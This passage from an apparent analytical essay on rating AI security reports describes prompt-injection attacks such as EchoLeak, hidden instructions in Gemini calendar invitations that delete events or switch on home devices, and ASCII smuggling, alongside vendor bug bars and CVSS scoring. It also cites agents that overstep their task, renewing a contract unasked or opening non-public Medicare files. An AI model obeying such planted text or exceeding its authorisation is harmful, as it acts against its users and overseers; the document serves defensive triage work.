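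EchoLeak, which could leak a conversation's worth of data, received a higher label than the Copilot flaw, which could give an attacker control of a developer's machine. Likelihood explains at least part of the difference. The Copilot attack required a developer to open material containing the planted text and have the agent work on it, while EchoLeak required only an email and a recipient working as usual. Still, at least one other researcher reported the Copilot flaw independently and another seems to have found it in parallel, so "less likely" looks optimistic.

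### Calendar invitations that reached the home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tried to measure such risks in three assistants built on Google's Gemini model: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The attacker, who needed only the victim's email address, hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or a shared document. The instructions took effect after the victim asked Gemini about meetings, messages or files. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

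The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes. Planted text can distort the current conversation or enter the assistant's long-term memory. It can misuse the tool that read it, as when an invitation made Gemini delete other events. It can also trigger a different tool, which is how the researchers used an invitation to switch on a boiler and open the windows of a flat. On Android phones, it can start other apps, which let the researchers add the victim to a video call or send out the subject of an email through the browser. Google had designed the system so that one tool could not start another directly. The planted text got around this because the calendar tool's output went to the central model, which then called the other tool when the user typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks".

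The researchers adapted their rating method from a car cybersecurity standard. For each scenario, they rated impact on four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and kept the highest rating. They rated likelihood as the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. They describe a typical attack as scoring 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time and 2 for the rest, which averages 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

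"Invitation Is All You Need" reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Its list of 14 has four critical, two very high and four high, which is 71%. The 73% would match 11 out of 15, perhaps because the table gives the video call two entry routes. A larger problem is that the threshold for "high" is low. Nearly all the attacks are rated very likely, and at that level a moderate impact is enough, so turning on someone's lights is rated high. Only six of the 14, or 43%, are rated very high or critical. One scenario, planting disinformation in Gemini's memory, comes from someone else's earlier demonstration.

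The individual ratings are more useful than the percentage. The researchers rated deleting calendar events, the nearest match to finding E, as medium overall, with only a minor impact because the user can reschedule them. They rated both leaking emails and opening a window as critical. The window's rating is mainly due to the risk that someone might photograph the resident, which they rated higher than the risk of burglary.

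Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted text. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on live products.

Nassi and colleagues estimate, but did not test, that a combination of defences would bring every risk down to medium or lower. They assumed that attackers would then need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced knowledge of AI, details of Google's defences and months of preparation. On those assumptions, the likelihood score averages 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". Adding one point to any factor would return the risk of email theft to "high".

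### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Two widely used rules offer a quicker check than working through six lists. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into stealing its user's data. Willison lists 14 affected products or features between April 2023 and February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all such cases, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

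When an assistant meets the trifecta's conditions, a successful injection can lead to data theft, and how bad the theft can be depends on the private data within reach. This explains finding D and EchoLeak well. But the trifecta doesn't measure how much data is at stake, so an assistant with access to one person's shopping list and an assistant with access to a law firm's files both match.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. If the mail assistant's operator removed every way to send data out, including links and images, the trifecta would be incomplete, but a shared document could still make the assistant delete a month of appointments. Opening a window doesn't send private data anywhere either. In the GitHub Copilot flaw, an attacker who controlled the computer could destroy data as well as steal it.

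Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and widens it to cover such cases. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. "Change state" includes deleting, buying and running code. Finding E therefore has all three properties if the calendar counts as private or sensitive, which it should.

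Under the rule, removing any one property should prevent the worst consequences of an injection. Meta illustrates this with an email assistant that a spam message tries to turn against its owner. The operator can stop the attack at any of three points, by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real data, or by allowing it to send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

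The prediction is weaker when the harm falls outside the user's own systems. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads arbitrary web pages, fills in forms and sends many requests, but has no access to sensitive data. A hostile page could still make it flood someone else's website with junk, which would harm the website's owner far more than the user.

Another example is a coding agent that works on an organisation's live systems and reads only trusted material. No outsider can plant instructions in that material, but the agent might still delete the wrong database by mistake. Meta says the rule does not protect against agent mistakes, excessive privileges or spam. But its diagram labels every overlap of two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). A triager who relied on the diagram could close a serious report because the agent had only two of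 the three properties.

Both rules work best as a reason to investigate further. When a report concerns an agent with all three properties, someone should work through the six lists the same day. An agent with only two may still be able to do serious damage, and working through the lists will show whether it can.

### Tool abuse with and without an attacker

Tool abuse can begin with the user, with a third party who hijacks the agent, or with the agent itself.

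When the user is responsible, the severity depends largely on whose permissions the tool uses. Someone who talks the mail assistant into deleting his own messages could have deleted them himself. If the assistant works through an operator's account with wider permissions, the same conversation might give him access to records he could not open himself. The researcher who reached ChatGPT's cloud credentials found a case of this kind. The damage can also be financial, as when a customer manipulates a shop's chatbot into granting a discount.

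Third-party hijacking covers EchoLeak, the GitHub Copilot flaw, the Gemini invitations and findings D and E. The agent uses the victim's authority on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker can do no more than the victim's permissions allow.

An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices discovers that its company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. In a similar real case in 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

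Classification schemes that assume there is an attacker handle such cases badly. As with finding F, nobody supplied malicious input, so a triager may file the report as a model error and send it to a quality team. But an agent that opens somebody else's files has done something no one authorised. The people affected may never have used the product and may not know it has a reporting channel.

Four of the six factors that Nassi and colleagues average to estimate likelihood are the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time. None of these applies when an agent misjudges a situation without an attacker involved. A better estimate would measure how often ordinary tasks lead the agent into the same situation. If an agent runs thousands of times a day, a rare misjudgement may happen every week. Filters against planted text won't help, because these misjudgements happen without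 it.

OpenAI recommends treating any failure or misuse as an incident if it creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. Severity then depends on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments may be exposed. This approach works whatever the origin of the failure or misuse, and it separates attempts that a control blocked from those that succeeded. The origin still belongs in the record because it determines who should fix the problem.

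### When a click lowers severity

Finding E involves a click, and the operator will probably argue that the victim approved the deletion. The argument confuses two kinds of click.

Some clicks only trigger an attack, like the click on the link in the first version of EchoLeak. Requiring such a click makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't change its consequences. Nassi and colleagues call their Gemini attacks "1/2-click" because the victim has to ask about her calendar but probably does so several times a day. An attack that requires the victim to accept an invitation to an unknown site faces a much bigger obstacle.

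Other clicks are decisions, which can lower severity by preventing the worst outcome. Suppose that in finding E the calendar software, not the model, opened a window that listed 14 appointments by name, identified the document as the source of the request and offered a button to cancel the request. Most people would cancel it, and anyone who accepted would know what they were losing. The worst outcome without the user's informed agreement would then be the annoyance of answering the question.

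The actual offer to "tidy up" meets none of these conditions. The model also wrote the offer after reading the hostile document, so the attacker indirectly chose the words. The approval is a formality, so a triager should rate finding E as if the assistant had deleted the appointments without asking.

Users may approve even an accurate, specific confirmation window without reading it if it appears thirty times a day. Meta mentions a user "blindly confirming a warning" as one way a design that follows its rule can still fail, but gives no figures on how often this happens. An operator that wants credit for a confirmation window should provide its own data, such as how many users decline when testers insert a harmful request. If nearly everyone accepts, the window offers little protection.

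The timing of an approval also matters. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each message before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and their contents might leave by another permitted route. In finding D, a confirmation before sending would block the email to the outsider. It would not stop a leak through an image in the assistant's answer, the route EchoLeak used in a product that couldn't send email.

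A reliable undo can reduce the severity of finding E more than a weak confirmation step. If the calendar keeps deleted appointments for a month and notifies the victim of what the assistant removed, she can restore them in a minute, and a medium rating like the one in the Gemini study seems fair. But if the deletion is silent and permanent, and the calendar belongs to a clinic, patients may miss treatment before anyone notices. The finding should then get a much higher rating, even though the planted document and the victim's click are the same.

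## How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI classify reports

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have each published rules for reports about their AI products. Microsoft assigns severity levels, Google sets rewards for the kinds of attack it wants reported, and OpenAI lists the conditions a report must meet to be considered. The same finding can be "Critical" at Microsoft, "up to $15,000" at Google and "in scope" at OpenAI, but only Microsoft's label describes severity.

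### Microsoft's severity levels

A bug bar is a vendor's list of criteria for rating flaws. Microsoft's published bug bar for AI systems has four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The company's security response centre uses it as a guideline when triaging reports, and also considers how easy each flaw is to exploit.

Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without interaction from the victim. It rates the injection Important if the victim has to do something, such as click. It uses the same two ratings for input perturbation, which means altering a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces a wrong output.

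Finding D, the email that empties a mailbox, is therefore Critical, and finding E, the document that gets appointments deleted, is Important. Ordinary use of the product evidently doesn't count as interaction, because Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical even though an employee had to ask Copilot a question first. But under the bar, a click by the victim lowers the rating by one level regardless of what they understood, whether they approved a vague offer to "tidy up" the calendar or an honest list of the appointments.

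The bar also describes an attacker who can only "influence or manipulate the generated output", but the severity for this case is blank in the June 2026 version. This could be an error, or Microsoft may have left the rating open because it depends on the product. Microsoft's earlier statements favour the second explanation. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced the bar, put a manipulated answer out of scope if only the attacker saw it. It promised a higher severity if other users saw the answer directly or if someone used it to make decisions that affected them. Microsoft (2024) similarly thought jailbreaks should have no severity of their own because severity depends on the consequences. It considered an incident limited if only one user saw the harmful output, and more serious if it involved automated actions or output that others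 could see.

People already exploit this kind of flaw, so a triager shouldn't take a missing rating to mean that it is harmless. Microsoft has observed numerous real attempts at what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Companies publish links that open a visitor's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt instructing it to remember the company as a source to recommend. How well this works varies between assistants and has changed over time. A planted memory is arguably Important because it alters the victim's data after a click. The bar has no rating for a web page that biases a single answer in the same way without changing the assistant's memory.

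Microsoft no longer treats finding B, the leaked system prompt, as a vulnerability. The bar originally listed prompt extraction as a flaw type, with severity depending on how confidential the prompt was. The change makes sense, given how easily researchers extract these prompts. It also makes operators responsible for keeping anything users must not see out of the system prompt.

Microsoft handles reports of harmful content separately. It lists eleven categories, from hate speech to chemical and biological weapons, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, without assigning a severity rating "at this stage". The scope decision depends on the depth of the model's answer, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the product. The response centre cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which must go through other channels.

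Finding A (crude language, or facts that any search turns up) would fall under Microsoft's category of inappropriate language. Finding C (the universal jailbreak for cyberattacks) fits the category of malicious uses, which covers output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm. Microsoft would probably investigate C and might well reject A. If it accepted both, though, it would label both "in scope", and an engineer would need some other reason to start with C.

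### Why another user's prompt is only "Important"

Microsoft sorts data into four classes: highly confidential, confidential, general and public. Under its AI bug bar, a flaw that lets an attacker extract other users' inputs through the model is rated Important at most, even if those inputs are highly confidential. Microsoft's separate bug bar for online services rates missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data as Critical, and it lists customer data as an example of highly confidential data. Exposure of the same data can therefore be rated Important or Critical, depending on how it leaked.

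Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the results of input extraction are uncertain. Microsoft classifies input extraction as inferential information disclosure, in which an attacker infers information through normal use of the model instead of copying it directly from a server. An attacker who times a server's responses to guess what another customer typed might recover only part of the prompt, or get it wrong.

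This reason is weak. Microsoft recognises a flaw in this group only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, which already excludes the doubtful cases. The group also includes model theft, which is rated Critical when the model is confidential. Microsoft's example of input extraction is a crafted input that makes the model reveal part of another user's text, which is closer to reading the text than to inferring it.

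Microsoft may have been thinking of scale, since a thief who copies a model gets all of it, while someone who extracts inputs may get only a fragment of one conversation. But the online services bar doesn't require a minimum number of victims for a Critical rating. Another company that borrows Microsoft's levels would do better to rate the exposure by what the attacker can read, and to lower the likelihood if the method is unreliable.

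The cap mainly affects timing attacks and crafted inputs. If planted text extracts the data without a click, the finding is a prompt injection and Critical. The cap also doesn't apply to Finding F, the faulty cache, because it isn't an inference through the model. Microsoft assesses flaws that expose information in other ways under its existing definitions, so F is a Critical access control failure. Even for timing attacks and crafted inputs, the cap makes little practical difference, because Microsoft says that it always prioritises fixing both important and critical issues in its online services.

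### Google's eight categories

Google used to handle AI reports under a programme for product abuse. In October 2025 it opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presents it as a single set of rules and rewards for both abuse and security problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue is in scope if interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral to it.

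SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The third tier covers most other AI features in Google products.

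TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories of attack, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The table shows the highest base rewards reported at launch.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 (flagship), $15,000 (standard) |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 (flagship and standard), $10,000 (other) |
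| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google site where other users see it, without a warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a confidential model's complete parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lastingly manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets around access controls and takes data | Lower |
| Unauthorised use | Switches on server-side features without permission | Lower |
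| Cross-user denial of service | Lastingly stops the service for someone else | Lower |

Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports a $5,000 reward for phishing enablement and model theft. The figure for context manipulation is less certain because it comes from a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. The lowest reward is $100 for denial of service in a standard product, according to Miliani (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000.

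Google directs reports of jailbreaks and other content problems to the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this function records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is reasonable for finding A, which thousands of users may report in slightly different forms. It works less well for finding C, because someone who has spent weeks on a universal jailbreak has to submit it through the same channel as complaints about rude answers, and the programme pays nothing for it.

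Google's programme excludes prompt injections that only produce strange or forbidden text, which Google treats as a content problem like a jailbreak. Injections with more serious effects can qualify. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. heise online's *Google* also reports that injections qualify if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account. Several press reports, including SecurityWeek's, state that the programme excludes prompt injection. A researcher who took them literally might never report finding D, which is worth up to $15,000.

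Google made the same distinction in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new programme. Under those rules, Google accepted invisible prompt injections that changed a victim's account and rejected jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. It accepted an extracted system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and it excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

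### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI has two public programmes. The Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, including ways for users to access features or data beyond their permissions. OpenAI added the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety problems outside that scope. The two programmes' teams both triage reports and may transfer them between programmes.

The safety programme's central category is third-party hijacking of agents. To qualify, an attacker's text must take over a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information at least 50% of the time. This threshold excludes attacks that succeed only by chance, but it doesn't measure severity.

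OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent that performs forbidden actions on its own website at scale. Another clause covers any other potentially harmful action by an agent if the report shows plausible and material harm. This clause doesn't require an attacker, so it could cover an agent that opens someone else's files while doing an ordinary task. Microsoft's prompt injection ratings and Google's two best-paid categories all involve an attacker and a victim. OpenAI's remaining categories cover its proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, and ways around its account checks, bans and controls on automated use.

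OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, except in private campaigns it occasionally runs for particular kinds of harm, such as biological risks. For example, it doesn't want reports of jailbreaks that produce rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. Finding A matches these two examples almost exactly.

OpenAI considers everything else case by case. It may reward a flaw that opens a direct path to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Eligibility therefore depends partly on how easy the flaw is to fix. This is useful for a company that wants reports it can act on, but it excludes dangerous flaws that have no discrete fix. Finding C is likely to be ineligible for that reason, and also because most of the people it harms are not users.

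### The six findings under each scheme

The table shows how each company's rules would apply if the mail and calendar assistant were one of its flagship products. "Silent" means the published rules don't address the point.

| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crude language or easily found facts | Content issue, probably out of scope; no severity | Not eligible; in-product feedback | Out of scope |
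| B: system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Silent in the launch categories; earlier rules required sensitive information | Silent on system prompts; OpenAI's own might count as proprietary information |
| C: universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | Content issue, probably in scope; no severity | Not eligible; in-product feedback | Out of the public programme; perhaps a private campaign |
| D: email that leaks a mailbox | Critical | Data exfiltration, up to $15,000 | In scope if it works at least half the time; silent on severity |
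| E: document that gets appointments deleted | Important | Rogue action, up to $20,000 | In scope if it works at least half the time; silent on severity |
| F: cache that mixes up customers | Critical, under the online services bar | Outside the AI programme, because no model is involved; a matter for Google's general programme | Security Bug Bounty; the safety rules are silent on severity |

All three companies accept D and E, where an outsider harms a user, and none needs a special rule for F, which is an ordinary software bug. Microsoft rates D above E because the victim doesn't have to click, but Google offers more for the category that contains E because it pays most for attacks that change an account. Microsoft's order is better for these two findings because nobody can undo the theft in D, though Google's order suits an attack that unlocks a front door.

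Finding C gets no severity rating under any of the three schemes. All three companies have at some point asked whether the information is available elsewhere, which is a good way to tell C from A. But only Microsoft uses the answer to accept some content reports. Google used it in its earlier rules, and OpenAI uses it in its current ones, as a further reason to reject reports. A team that copied either set of rules would therefore need its own procedure for the rare jailbreak that gives people a dangerous ability they didn't have.

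### What rewards reveal about priority

Reward tables show which results a company most wants to hear about. Google offers four times as much for attacks that change a victim's account as for attacks that lastingly manipulate the victim's AI environment. This suggests that Google considers the first harm more serious, although severity is only one of several factors in a reward.

Microsoft's payments also depend on the quality of the report. For its consumer Copilot, Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a Critical inference manipulation flaw, the class that includes prompt injection, and up to $4,000 for an Important one. A low-quality report of a Critical flaw earns only $2,000, so a high-quality report of an Important flaw can earn twice as much.

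Microsoft's payments also depend on the product. A Moderate flaw of the same kind earns up to $1,000 in the consumer Copilot but nothing in its business counterpart, Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though the business data is probably more sensitive. In *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025), Microsoft introduced payments of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in the consumer products, arguing that even these can have significant implications for security. That is equally true of the business product, so the decision to pay nothing must reflect something else, such as where Microsoft wants researchers to spend their time.

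Google's earlier abuse programme based its rewards on likelihood as well as impact. A technique with high impact and high probability earned up to $13,337. One with high impact and low probability earned $1,337, the same as one with low impact and high probability. The amounts therefore reflected something close to risk, and anyone who read them as severity ratings would have badly underrated a rare but disastrous attack.

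How hard a flaw is to find also affects the reward for reporting it. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google revised its Android and Chrome programmes to favour flaws that automated AI tools struggle to find. Google stopped paying additional rewards for some serious browser flaws, including ones that let an attacker run code, although these flaws are as harmful as they were before the change.

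Total payouts are even less informative. Google said in October 2025 that it had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports since 2023. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* mentions an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the total includes the event, nearly all the money came from it, so the total reflects how much invited experts can find and is weak evidence of how common the flaws are.

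Scope also depends on how many reports a company can read. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme because invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. The flaws in those products are no less severe than before. Other exclusions from bounty programmes may likewise mean only that the company lacks the capacity to separate valid reports from invalid ones.

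Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these decisions. Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main programme from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaw and a waiting period has passed. The announcement doesn't mention the AI programme. If Google extended the policy to that programme, only the two best-paid categories would normally qualify. Rejected reports, which cause most of the arguments, would stay private.

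### The dispute over hidden text in Gemini

One of these rejections became public in autumn 2025. The security company FireTail had tested several assistants with ASCII smuggling, which hides text in characters that a model reads but a screen doesn't show. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks to the victim like an ordinary "Meeting". Gemini also reads the hidden text and can give the victim false details, such as a different organiser. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* adds that the method could direct users to malicious websites.

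FireTail reported this to Google on 18 September and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News, so it published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's position that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the attacker still has to deceive a person. In *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, TechRadar interpreted this position as making the end user responsible.

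Google's reply is consistent with its new categories. A false answer about a meeting doesn't change the victim's account or send data out, and the phishing category covers only web code planted on a Google site. The earlier abuse rules were broader and accepted injections into tools whose response someone uses "to make decisions that directly affect victim users". Gemini arguably fits that description when a person relies on its answer about an invitation to decide which link to open, although Google may have meant only decisions that software makes.

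The researcher objects that the attack exploits the trust people place in an assistant that reads their mail and calendar. This is a good objection. People can learn to distrust a strange email, but here they can't see the suspicious text, and the false statement comes from Google's own product. This is a cross-user finding, however Google classifies it, because an outsider wrote the text and the victim received false information without agreeing to any of it.

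The severity of the Gemini flaw depends on whether Gemini or the victim sends the information. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) warns in its headline that the flaw could send sensitive information to a stranger, which blurs this distinction. If hidden text made Gemini send the information itself, the attack would be data exfiltration under Google's own rules, and the refusal to fix it would be indefensible. If Gemini only tells the victim something false and she then sends the information, as in the calendar example, the severity is lower and Google's description is partly right.

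Even a mild flaw can deserve a quick fix if the fix is easy. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove invisible characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Removing them would close one route for attackers with apparently little effort. Google's best counterargument is that attackers can hide text in other ways that this fix wouldn't stop. In Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025), the analyst Mitch Ashley lists tiny fonts, white text and HTML tags. A few months before FireTail's finding, a researcher named Figueroa had used concealed text in an email to make Gemini's summary show a false notice that could lead the reader into a phone scam. Google could treat these other methods as a single problem of summaries that repeat text their readers can't see.

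Microsoft's bug bar wouldn't have settled the argument either, because it shows no rating for attacks that only influence the generated output. That includes an outsider making an assistant give someone else a false answer without taking data or performing an action.

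## What CVSS and AIVSS scores show and miss

CVSS scores the severity of flaws in any software, and OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has drafted an extension for AI agents called AIVSS. Both calculate a score from an analyst's description of the flaw, so two people who describe it in the same terms always get the same number. For language model products, the analyst's judgements about how to describe the flaw often determine the score, so scoring may not settle disputes such as the one over hidden text in Gemini.

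### How CVSS calculates a score

The CVSS base score doesn't reflect who uses the product or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight questions, which *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) summarises. The table shows Microsoft's answers for EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. The answers come from GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

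| Metric | Question | EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From how far away can someone attack? | Over a network (N) | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | How hard are the conditions for success? | Low (L) | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None (N) | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Does someone other than the attacker have to take part? | No (N) | 0.85 |
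| Scope (S) | Can the attack affect resources beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component? | Yes, "changed" (C) | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks? | High (H) | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | Low (L) | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | How much stops working? | None (N) | 0 |

Multiplying the weights for vector, complexity, privileges and interaction gives exploitability:

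exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three kinds of loss combine so that each extra loss adds less than it would on its own:

loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

For changed scope, the rest of the calculation is:

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29

CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so EchoLeak scores 9.3. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. If EchoLeak's scope were rated unchanged, its impact would be 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217 and the factor of 1.08 would not apply. The sum of impact and exploitability would then be 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2, so changing only the scope rating moves the same attack from Critical to High.

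### Two official scores for EchoLeak

The GCVE record also contains NIST's assessment of EchoLeak, which is 7.5. NIST chose unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. Removing only the integrity loss from Microsoft's vector would give 8.6, and changing only the scope would give 8.2, so both choices contribute to NIST's lower score.

Microsoft's answer on integrity is easier to defend, because the planted text changed what Copilot wrote to the employee. The scope question is harder. Feng and colleagues cite an example from the CVSS specification in which a Microsoft Word flaw that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files leaves scope unchanged, because Word and those files fall under the same authority. Copilot likewise read data that the employee's own permissions covered, which supports NIST's reading. But the data left through the employee's browser, and analysts usually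 score a web server flaw as changing scope when it takes effect in a visitor's browser. Both readings are defensible, and a company that promises to fix Critical flaws faster would treat EchoLeak differently depending on which reading it used.

Microsoft and NIST agree that EchoLeak needs no user interaction, although an employee had to ask Copilot a question. If the attack had required a click, as the researchers' earliest version did, Microsoft's vector would give 8.2. It would also give 8.2 with no click and unchanged scope. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, scores another Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosure flaw at 8.2. Either combination would produce that score, so a triager would need the vector to know whether the victim had to do anything.

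Microsoft's full vector for EchoLeak also records that nobody had demonstrated working exploit code and that an official fix existed. CVSS uses these facts to calculate a separate temporal score, which is 8.1 for EchoLeak.

### Separate impacts in version 4.0

CVSS 4.0 drops the Scope metric and has the analyst rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, first for the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA) and then for any subsequent systems that the attack reaches through it (SC, SI and SA). OWASP considers the second set particularly important for agents, because a compromised agent often affects the tools, services and other agents connected to it.

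For finding D, the email that leaks a mailbox, an analyst using version 3.1 must decide whether the assistant and the mailbox share a security authority, and the answer changes the scoring formula. Under version 4.0, the analyst can record a large loss of confidentiality in the mail server as an effect on a subsequent system. Another analyst who considers the assistant and the mail server a single system would record the loss under VC. The two analysts may still get different scores, but a reader can see which system each of them thinks lost the data.

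Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into passive, which covers ordinary use, and active, which requires a deliberate step. The passive category suits zero-click attacks on assistants, where the victim often has to ask an innocent question first. Version 4.0 also adds a metric for conditions that must exist before an attack can work. It replaces the formula with a lookup table based on expert comparisons, so nobody can calculate a score by hand the way it was done above.

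None of this solves the problem of jailbreaks. CVSS is meant to rate what the flaw itself makes possible, not everything a person might do with the information. If finding C helps someone attack a hospital's network, an analyst might count the hospital as a subsequent system, but the attacker would still have to carry out a separate attack, and its outcome would depend partly on the hospital's own weaknesses.

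### Why a jailbreak can score 0.0 or 4.3

A jailbreak whose forbidden text stays in the user's own session causes no obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an analyst rates all three impacts as None, the CVSS score is 0.0, however easy the jailbreak is. Another analyst could argue that the product's output has lost some integrity because the operator didn't authorise the text. For a logged-in user, the vector would then be AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N, which gives an exploitability subscore of 2.835, an impact subscore of 1.412 and an overall score of 4.3 (Medium).

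An analyst who rates the integrity loss from the same jailbreak as High gets 6.5, and one who also marks the scope as changed gets 7.7. Real scores depend on this judgement too. Intruder, a security company's vulnerability tracker, lists a Microsoft Copilot flaw that allows tampering over a network. The only impact in its score of 7.5 is a High integrity loss, and rating that loss Low would give 5.3.

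The table applies version 3.1 to the six findings in the mail and calendar assistant.

| Finding | Main assumptions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: crude language or easily found facts | No loss, or a low integrity loss | 0.0 or 4.3 |
| B: system prompt | Logged-in user, low confidentiality loss | 4.3 |
| C: universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | No loss, or a low integrity loss | 0.0 or 4.3 |
| D: email that leaks a mailbox | NIST's or Microsoft's answers for EchoLeak | 7.5 or 9.3 |
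| E: document that gets appointments deleted | Victim must click; low or high integrity loss | 4.3 or 6.5 |
| F: cache that mixes up customers | Logged-in user, high confidentiality loss; scope unchanged or changed | 6.5 or 7.7 |

CVSS sensibly ranks D highest, but its other results are less useful. A, B, C and E can all score 4.3, although their harms range from an insult to a victim's lost appointments. CVSS rates F only Medium if the scope is unchanged, while Microsoft's own rules rate it Critical. CVSS lowers F's score because the person who sees the data needs an account, but every employee of every customer has one.

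The strict reading is better for jailbreaks, because integrity normally concerns information that someone else relies on, and a user who provoked an answer himself hasn't been deceived by it. But a queue sorted by score would then put C at the bottom, next to A. A team can avoid this by recording "CVSS not applicable" instead of 0.0 and separately rating the harm that occurs outside the product.

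### How AIVSS adds to a CVSS score

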